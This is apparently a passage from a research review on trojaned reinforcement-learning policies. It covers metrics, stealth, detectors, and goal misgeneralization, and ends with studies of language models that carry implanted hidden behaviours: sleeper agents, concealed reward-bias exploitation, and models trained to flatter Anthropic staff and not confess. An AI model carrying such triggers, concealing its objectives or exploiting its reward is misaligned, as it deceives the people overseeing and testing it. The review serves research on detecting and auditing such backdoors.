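The formal version also treats a one-frame patch as a trigger of length 1, so it uses the same formula for an agent that returns to normal when the patch disappears and for one that never does. The two agents differ in how states change from triggered back to normal, which the policy formula doesn't specify.

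## Measuring success, stealth and cost

Researchers use "attack success rate" for several metrics. All of them measure how often an agent takes the target action a⁺ when it sees the trigger, but they differ in how the agent picks its actions and where the triggered states come from.

Rathbun and colleagues take the probability that the trojaned policy π̃ gives to the target action in a triggered state s̃, and average it over many states:

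attack success rate = average of π̃(a⁺|s̃)

*TooBadRL* measures the fraction of triggered steps on which the agent took the target action, instead of averaging the probability that the policy gives that action. The two methods agree on average if the agent samples its actions from the policy, but they can differ a lot if the tester always uses the most probable action. Suppose a policy gives the target action a probability of 40% in every triggered state and gives three other actions 20% each. The mean probability is 40%, but the tester would record the target action on 100% of triggered steps.

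In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues measured attack success by adding the trigger to states from normal episodes. Vyas and colleagues instead counted target actions during triggered episodes, where earlier target actions have changed the game. An agent that stands still under the trigger may see almost the same screen a thousand times, so a high success rate could come from very few distinct states. States from normal episodes are more varied but leave out the odd positions that the trojan leads to. Testing on normal states suits attacks that show the trigger briefly, while testing in triggered episodes suits attacks that leave it on.

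A success rate also needs a baseline: how often a normally trained agent takes the target action in the same triggered states. Kiourti and colleagues don't report this in their 2020 paper, although their 2019 version shows that normal agents usually spread their choices over several actions. The baseline matters most when the target action is harmless. Rathbun and colleagues (2025), for example, used standing still as the target action in Breakout. If a normal agent already stood still in 60% of the triggered states, a trojan with a 100% success rate would change its behaviour in only 40% of them.

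If the trojaned agent chooses the target action at rate p and the normal agent does so at rate b, a simple correction is (p − b)/(1 − b). Vyas and colleagues report a rate of 26.9% for TrojDRL on Breakout. Setting b to 25%, the rate for random play among four actions, gives a corrected rate of 2.5%.

### Return without the trigger

The benign return ratio is the trojaned agent's return on the clean task divided by a normal agent's. Vyas and colleagues call it "clean data accuracy", which is misleading because it compares returns. The ratio makes sense only when returns are positive, and scores in CAGE-2, the network-defence task, are negative. If a normal agent scored −40 and a trojaned one −60, the ratio would be 150%, although the trojaned agent did worse.

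*TooBadRL* avoids this problem by rescaling returns with the best and worst ones observed for the task:

(return − worst)/(best − worst)

Pong scores run from −21 to 21. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a fall from 18 to 9 becomes a fall from 0.93 to 0.71, even though the raw score has halved. The rescaled score isn't measured against a normal agent's, so 0.9 could mean no loss or a noticeable one.

Kiourti and colleagues use the performance gap, the difference between the trojaned agent's performance and a normal agent's, expressed in the game's own units. A tester has to measure it both with and without the trigger, because the attacker wants a large gap with the trigger and a gap near zero without it.

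Averaging over training runs can hide a failed attack. Suppose one run produces an agent that plays perfectly but ignores the trigger, and another produces an agent that always takes the target action when triggered but can't play. Success and clean performance both average 50%, yet neither agent is a working trojan. Something like this may have happened when *TooBadRL* tested TrojDRL on MountainCar with PPO. The harmonic mean of the average clean performance (0.40) and average success (0.83) is 0.54, but the reported combined score is 0.28. The numbers would roughly fit if 40% of the runs learned the task and took the target action about half the time, while the rest failed the task completely and nearly always took the target action.

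### Success and damage

Vyas and colleagues also measure damage, as the percentage drop in the trojaned agent's return when the trigger appears. They call this the attack effectiveness rate, and it often disagrees with the success rate:

- In Space Invaders, agents trojaned by TrojDRL took the target action 27% of the time, and those trojaned by InfrectroRL did so 100% of the time. Return fell by 73% in both cases.
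- In Beam Rider, all four attacks had a success rate of 100%, but the drop in return ranged from 76% to 93%.
- In Breakout, TrojDRL's agents took the target action barely more often than random play would, yet lost 53% of their return.

The Breakout agents may have reacted to the trigger in some way other than taking the target action. The trigger could also have harmed a normal agent. This measure can't rule that out because it compares the trojaned agent only with itself. Percentages are awkward for Pong, where an agent that falls from 20 to −20 has lost 200% of its score. Vyas and colleagues report a drop of exactly 100% in that game for three of the four attacks, so they presumably capped or rescaled the figure.

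Kiourti and colleagues measure damage by the number of consecutive triggered states before the agent loses a life (the time to failure) and the points gained in that time. Each cell below gives the mean number of states, then the mean number of points.

| Game | Strong targeted | Weak targeted | Untargeted | Normal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 / 1 | 27 / 1 | 32 / 2 | 822 / 250 |
| Q*bert | 34 / 70 | 35 / 658 | 68 / 965 | 570 / 7,890 |
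| Seaquest | 33 / 10 | 40 / 7 | 124 / 32 | 274 / 220 |
| Space Invaders | 75 / 2 | 140 / 13 | 102 / 50 | 221 / 161 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 / 0 | 483 / 0 | 446 / 0 | 664 / 13,870 |

A tester needs both measures because in some games only one clearly reveals the damage. Either would reveal it in Breakout, but in Crazy Climber only the points clearly do, for all three kinds of trojan. In Q*bert, the agent with the untargeted trojan gains about 14 points per state, the same as the normal agent, and scores less only because it dies sooner.

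Time to failure also measures part of the attacker's effort after deployment, since it is the number of consecutive states in which the attacker has to show the trigger. The metric applies only to tasks with a clear failure, such as losing a life.

### Four meanings of stealth

Researchers may call an attack stealthy because the agent's return, the rewards, the trigger or the finished network looks normal. Evidence that one of these looks normal does little to show that the others do.

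A tester can check whether an agent's return is normal by comparing it with that of normally trained agents on the clean task, but small losses are hard to detect. *BehaviorGuard* reports a mean of 445 points and a standard deviation of 125 for its Breakout agent without the trigger. If that standard deviation is across episodes, a tester would need about 500 episodes from each of two agents for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% loss. Differences between training runs make the comparison even harder. Rathbun and colleagues define stealth more strictly, as a small average difference in value over all ordinary states. Return from the starting state is a weaker test because an agent could become unable to recover from rare bad positions without much effect on its average score.

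A victim needs training logs to check the rewards, and false rewards like Q-Incept's can still pass a range check.

An unremarkable trigger is one that a filter or a person fails to detect. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* used a missing tile in Breakout's wall, which fits the look of the game but can't practically occur under its rules. State sanitization removed a white square from the corner of the screen but didn't fill in the missing tile, and the agent kept playing badly. This is good evidence that the missing tile gets past that filter, but only a test with people could show whether they would overlook it too.

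Another test is to inspect the finished network. In 2020, Kiourti and colleagues tried two detectors designed for image classifiers. One, activation clustering, groups training inputs by the activity they cause inside the network, on the expectation that altered inputs should form their own group. It failed because only one state in 4,000 was altered, so a sample of 10,000 would contain only two or three on average.

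The other detector, Neural Cleanse, needs no training data. For each action, it searches for a small pattern that makes the network choose that action. On a Breakout agent with an untargeted trojan, it found four different patterns, one per action, and missed the real trigger. On a Breakout agent with a targeted trojan, it found a patch close to the real one. Kiourti and colleagues therefore claim too much when they state that existing defences fail to identify TrojDRL's trojans.

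A detector can also monitor the network while the agent runs. In a grid world with lava, *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* reports classifiers that detected up to 92% of triggered episodes with a 3% false positive rate. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, about 97% of the alarms would be false.

By 2026, *BehaviorGuard* could distinguish clean from trojaned Atari agents by changes in their action probabilities, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It requires a record of clean behaviour for comparison, and its developers have not yet tested it on trojans trained to avoid such changes.

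### What an attack costs

The poisoning rate is the usual measure of cost, but it can omit some of the attacker's changes. Rathbun and colleagues define SleeperNets' budget as the share of observations that the attacker may alter. The attack also corrects the reward on the step before each triggered one, so a budget of 0.03% allows changes to almost 0.06% of steps.

Access is harder to quantify, and researchers disagree even about what an attack requires. Vyas and colleagues' comparison lists knowledge of the task's transition function as a requirement of SleeperNets, but Rathbun and colleagues' comparison doesn't. Rathbun and colleagues appear to be right, because SleeperNets estimates future return using only recorded episodes.

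Reports of an attack's computing time should include the search for settings that work. One of TrojDRL's Atari runs took 2.4 hours, so trying six settings three times each would take about 43 hours on the same machine. An attack such as BadRL also requires training a separate value network before the attack begins. If researchers report only the time for the final run, they understate the computation needed for an attack that requires a lot of tuning.

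### Different scores for the same attack

Several groups have tested TrojDRL and BadRL on Breakout and Q*bert. Each result below gives the success rate on Breakout, then on Q*bert.

| Test | Poisoning rate or other condition | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues, 2020 | 0.025% | 99–100% / 99–100% | Not tested |
| Cui and colleagues, 2023 | 0.003% / 0.002% | 27% / 35% | 100% / 100% |
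| Rathbun and colleagues, 2024, rewards of ±1 | Up to 0.03% | 98.5% / 88% | 41% / 15% |
| Rathbun and colleagues, 2024, rewards of ±5 | Up to 0.03% | 99.8% / 98% | 99% / 47% |
| Rathbun and colleagues, 2025, rewards within range | 0.1% / 0.3% | 99% / 23% | Not tested |
| Vyas and colleagues, 2025 | 150 test episodes | 27% / 33% | 90% / 50% |

The two papers by Rathbun and colleagues give the clearest evidence about the effect of limiting rewards. Both include tests of TrojDRL on PPO agents playing Q*bert. TrojDRL's success rate fell from 88% in the earlier test to 23% in the later one, which limited rewards, even though the later test altered at least ten times as large a share of steps. Under the limit, an agent that ignored the trigger received a reward of 0 instead of −1.

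TrojDRL stayed at 99% on Breakout under the same limit. This is surprising because Kiourti and colleagues found that their Breakout attack failed without the −1. The later test used PPO, a different trigger and about four times the poisoning rate, any of which could explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that the −1 helps in Breakout but is not necessary.

Much of the disagreement over BadRL probably arises because Cui and colleagues tested the full attack, while Rathbun and colleagues tested the weaker BadRL-M.

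Vyas and colleagues' low TrojDRL figures are harder to explain. The most likely reason is a very low poisoning rate, but their own similar attack, TrojanentRL, reached only 30% on Breakout at the original rate of 0.025%. TrojanentRL's trigger is a white pixel instead of a 3 × 3 patch, which may have made it harder to learn.

Estimates of damage vary even more. For TrojDRL on Breakout, the trigger reduces return by 3% in Cui and colleagues' results, 53% in Vyas and colleagues' and 93% in *BehaviorGuard*'s. Differences in how long the trigger stayed on could explain part of this variation, though Vyas and colleagues say they followed Cui and colleagues' evaluation method.

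Success rates can vary with the learning algorithm even within a single paper. *TooBadRL* reports success rates for TrojDRL on Lunar Lander of 34% against PPO, 13% against TRPO and 4% against A2C. Its PPO results for TrojDRL differ from those of Ma and colleagues by less than nine percentage points on seven of nine control tasks, so reruns can agree fairly closely when the tasks and algorithm are the same.

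Researchers also have more reason to tune their own attack than a competitor's. Ma and colleagues' attack, UNIDOOR, did worse in *TooBadRL*'s tests than in their own on six of the nine tasks. Its success rate fell from 85% to 61% on Hopper and from 89% to 72% on Acrobot. It did better on the other three tasks, so the results suggest poor tuning but don't prove it. The extra settings for SleeperNets in the six-task comparison are a clearer case of unequal tuning.

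When each result comes from only three training runs, chance can also make equally good attacks look different. If two attacks each work in 80% of runs and fail completely in the rest, their average success rates over three runs each will differ 58% of the time.

### What a fair report would contain

A fair report would let readers separate the effect of the trojan from the effects of the trigger, the tuning and chance. It would include:

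- the success rate for the trojaned agent and for several normally trained agents on the same triggered states, with the method of choosing actions
- the return of both kinds of agent with and without the trigger, in the task's own units, and how long the trigger stayed on
- the success rate and clean return of each training run as a pair, including failed runs
- the number and share of altered steps, counting changed rewards and actions as well as observations
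- the access the attacker used, and the computing time for all the settings tried
- the kind of stealth claimed, and a test of that kind
- rival attacks under the same algorithm, trigger, budget and reward limits, with as many settings tried for each

Before testing a rival attack under new conditions, researchers should also reproduce its published result in the original set-up. If TrojDRL reached 99% there and 27% in the new test, readers would know that the change of conditions caused the drop. Without that check, the 27% could equally come from a mistake in the rerun.

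## What trojaned policies show about hidden goals

Trojaned policies also serve as evidence in a wider argument about what testing can reveal. The argument has four steps:

1. A policy can score normally on every ordinary test and still contain other behaviour.
2. That behaviour can amount to a goal.
3. Good behaviour in tests therefore doesn't establish what a policy pursues.
4. Something similar could arise without an attacker.

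The trojan experiments are most directly relevant to the first two claims. The last claim is the most contested, because someone planted all of these trojans deliberately.

### Normal scores and other behaviour

In one sense the first claim is trivial, because a policy's actions on ordinary observations don't limit its actions on other observations. The SleeperNets theorems of Rathbun and colleagues also show that an ideal learner would end up with a policy that acts normally on ordinary observations and differently on triggered ones, provided that the trigger never occurs in the clean task. Under that condition, an "ordinary test" is one that can't contain the trigger.

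A real tester has only a sample of episodes. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that failures occur in fewer than about 0.3% of episodes like those sampled. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of episode.

Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could make testing even harder by having the policy react to the trigger only later, when it reaches a critical decision, or by adding a second trigger that switches the policy back to normal. They report no results for either idea.

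The strongest evidence for the first claim comes from trojans with a single target action. The hidden behaviour that looks most like a goal is that of Yang and colleagues' agent, which has a second destination. This agent did about as well as a normal one on the kind of grid used in training, but ordinary tests on much larger grids exposed it, making it one of the easier trojaned agents to catch.

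### A reflex or a goal

Suppose a trojaned agent on a 5 × 5 board always moves right once it has seen the trigger. If it starts in the second row, it ends up in the last square of that row, just as it would if it were trying to reach that square. Starting the agent in the fourth row would distinguish the two behaviors. An agent that only moves right would stop at the end of the fourth row, while one trying to reach the original square would go to the second row. A wall in the agent's path would also distinguish them, because the first agent would keep pushing against it and the second would go around it.

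Most trojans that researchers have planted are reflexes in this sense, because the attacker rewards the same target action in every triggered state.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a formal test that separates "agents" from "devices". It compares two explanations of a path τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces:

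p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) · η(d)

The first sum is over possible reward functions R, and p(τ|R) is the probability of the path if the policy were trying to maximise R. The second is over devices d, which are fixed rules for choosing actions. The weights η represent how plausible each reward function or device was beforehand. If p_agent is larger on average, the policy counts as goal-directed.

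Langosco and colleagues tried this on simulated paths in a grid world. One policy always went to the square where the goal used to be. The negative log-probability of its path was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so with natural logarithms the path was about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation. Another policy had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. Its path scored 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, which favours the device explanation. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the test is hard to use on larger tasks, because sensible weights are hard to choose and the sums quickly become too large to compute.

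Other definitions of goal-directedness could lead to different conclusions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) calls a policy goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few states. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only reflects how well a chosen model fits the system. The figures above do depend on which reward functions and devices are included. But a tester who mainly wants to predict the agent's behaviour can still check whether it walks round a new wall, without deciding whether that ability counts as goal-directedness.

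### What evidence would count

Three kinds of evidence would make it harder to dismiss hidden behaviour as a reflex:

- Flexibility: the agent reaches the same outcome from new starting points and in new layouts, using different actions.
- Recovery: if somebody moves the agent off course or blocks its route, it heads for the same outcome again.
- Editable internal variables: changing a few numbers inside the network changes the outcome the agent heads for but leaves its other skills intact.

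A study of an agent without a trojan shows how strong the last kind of evidence can be. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes could predict which way the agent would later step onto each square or push a box off it. Bush and colleagues then added the probes' weights to the network's memory cells to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

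This worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the agent's own route and 56% to 81% for a box's route, depending on the layer they edited. Edits of similar size from random probes worked in 4% to 34% of cases. The edits changed the agent's plan for solving the puzzle but not its aim of solving it, so even this result is stronger evidence of planning than of a particular final goal.

Yang and colleagues came closer to changing a final goal by editing LSTM cells, because their edits switched the agent's destination. However, they report no comparison with random edits.

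Yang and colleagues' evidence of flexibility also has a gap. The agent reached the attacker's destination on grids of many sizes with new arrangements of holes, but the destination was always at the top left, so an agent that simply moved up and left around the holes would do just as well. The researchers describe no test with the destination somewhere else, which would help to show whether the agent was seeking the destination or just heading in that direction.

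Ashcraft and Karra's LavaWorld agent is another partial case. The position of the lava varied, so the agent had to take different routes to the trigger shape, and it usually got there. But it had no recurrent memory, and the trigger was also the destination, so the agent may just have learned to approach the shape when it was visible. Ashcraft and Karra did not test whether the agent would return to the shape after losing sight of it.

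| Agent | Flexibility | Recovery | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojans with one target action | Same action in every triggered state | No outcome to return to | No test of a stored goal |
| LavaWorld trojan | Reached the shape in varied layouts | No direct test | No test |
| Yang and colleagues' trojan | Reached one corner in new layouts and sizes | Holes forced detours, but no direct test | Switched the destination, with no success rate |
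| Sokoban agent, no trojan | Solved new puzzles | Adapted its plans when walls appeared or vanished | Changed the route in 56% to 99% of cases |

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes a similar combination of controlled changes to the environment and probes of the network for agents built on language models. The same approach would suit a trojaned LSTM. A tester could show the trigger, remove it, move the attacker's destination and see where the agent goes.

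### What a passed test leaves open

Suppose 1% of available policies contain a trojan, and trojaned and normal policies both pass the ordinary tests 95% of the time. The tests screen out policies that perform poorly, but 1% of those that pass still contain a trojan because both groups pass equally often. If trojaned policies passed only half as often as normal ones, the share would fall to about 0.5%.

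The third claim in the argument is therefore fairly modest. It implies that the tester's concern should depend largely on how common hidden goals were before the test, not that a policy with good test results probably has one. If the hidden behaviour is only a reflex, the tests still fail to reveal everything the policy does, but "pursues" is too strong a word for what they miss.

Before any testing, the probability that a policy from an untrusted supplier has a hidden goal depends on how often suppliers tamper with their policies. If nobody has tampered with the policy, that probability depends on whether training produces hidden goals by itself.

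### Could it happen without an attacker?

A working trojan proves that a network can hold a hidden behaviour tied to a trigger, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one without an attacker. The attacker chooses a distinctive trigger, shows it throughout training and rewards the target action each time, while ordinary training does none of this deliberately.

Training may also erase behaviour that it no longer rewards. This is a likely reason Kiourti and colleagues' Breakout attack failed when they poisoned only the start of training.

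The main reply is that an agent can learn a wrong goal without any false rewards. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen if the intended goal and another goal earn the same rewards during training.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end.

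They then let the agent walk through the end wall to find out what it had learned. It continued to the right in all 114 cases, so reaching the wall was not its goal either. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

"Move right" is also close to the reflex in the 5 × 5 example. The CoinRun agent is more capable because it avoids enemies and obstacles, but it seems to have learned to head in a direction rather than to a particular place. The same could be true of Yang and colleagues' agent.

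CoinRun scores can make the failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference could come from better dodging. Another agent, trained with a method that let it keep learning from the test levels without seeing their rewards, went back for the coin, so the failure isn't inevitable.

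### Are these goals hidden?

A sceptic can answer that the CoinRun agent has nothing like a trojan, because it shows the same habit all the time and the designers discover the problem as soon as they move the coin. Langosco and colleagues also arranged the coincidence themselves by fixing the coin's position during training. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at seeking it.

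In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an example that they found "in the wild" rather than arranged, in an agent from an earlier project. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost points, although it could observe its own rewards. It still moved skilfully around the obstacles. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill rather than a wrong goal.

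Shah and colleagues count a goal as "attributable" if the agent does nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task. Their definition doesn't require the network to represent the goal internally, so it is easier to show that an agent has a wrong goal under this definition than under the three kinds of evidence above.

Adding variety to training also works best when designers know what to vary. Moving the coin is an obvious choice in a game with one coin. But Langosco and colleagues expect goals that merely coincide with the intended one to be common in complex environments, and designers may not think of them all. A trigger is an extreme case because the tester does not know which pattern matters.

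A maze-solving network comes closest to combining an unplanned goal with a switch. Langosco and colleagues trained it on mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested it on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and that corner. It chose the cheese about 71% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. The network was more likely to choose the cheese when it was close by in a straight line, even after controlling for the length of the path. An ordinary feature of the maze thus helped determine which goal the network pursued, without any attacker planning it.

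Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese's position. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards a place they had chosen, though the control was partial and moving the real cheese worked better. These channels represent the intended goal. They didn't find similar channels for the corner, so the unintended goal could still be little more than a habit of going up and right.

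The network went to the corner in more than a quarter of the test mazes, so a short test with the cheese in new places would reveal the problem.

In Yang and colleagues' agent, by contrast, ordinary observations on the empty 23 × 23 grid set off the attacker's policy, though nobody had intended them to. This is good evidence that a network can switch goals by accident, but weak evidence that it can acquire a second goal by accident, because the attacker had trained that goal deliberately.

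The attack results suggest that a programming error could also plant a reflex in a policy, because a false reward has the same effect on learning whether it comes from an attacker or a bug. Altering one state in 4,000 was enough in Kiourti and colleagues' Atari experiments, so an equally rare error might be enough if it consistently rewarded one action when one visible pattern was present. The experiments didn't test accidental errors, and most real errors are probably less consistent than an attacker.

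So far, researchers have found behaviour that an attacker hid behind a rare trigger, and unplanned wrong goals that become visible when conditions change. None of these experiments found an unplanned goal behind a rare trigger. This is only weak evidence that such goals don't exist, because a search could easily miss the trigger.

### Implanted objectives in language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues ran a similar experiment on language models, training them to have hidden behaviours that a trigger activates. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these behaviours could persist through standard safety training. So although later training removed the trojan in the Breakout case, it doesn't always do so. The experiment doesn't show how a trojan would arise without deliberate training.

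In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in its reward system and conceal that it was doing so, then tested whether auditors could find this objective without knowing what it was. Three of four teams found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. A victim who receives only a finished policy from an outsourced trainer also lacks those samples.

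Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test with 56 models. They implanted 14 behaviours, each in four ways, combining two methods of teaching the behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess. Many of the behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, are closer to habits than goals, though others, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, look more like goals.

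An automated investigator, itself a language model, questioned each target model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity did worse overall, though some helped with particular models.

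The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and in 22.2% on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

One of the 14 behaviours works much like a trojan. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, an AI company, and responds normally to everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation. When it could make the model write the user's messages, it discovered the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, because the model wrote messages from made-up users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger.

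These success rates may not hold for goals that arise by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that an explicit behaviour instilled by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. The investigator also knew that each model had a hidden behaviour, while an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know whether there was one to find.
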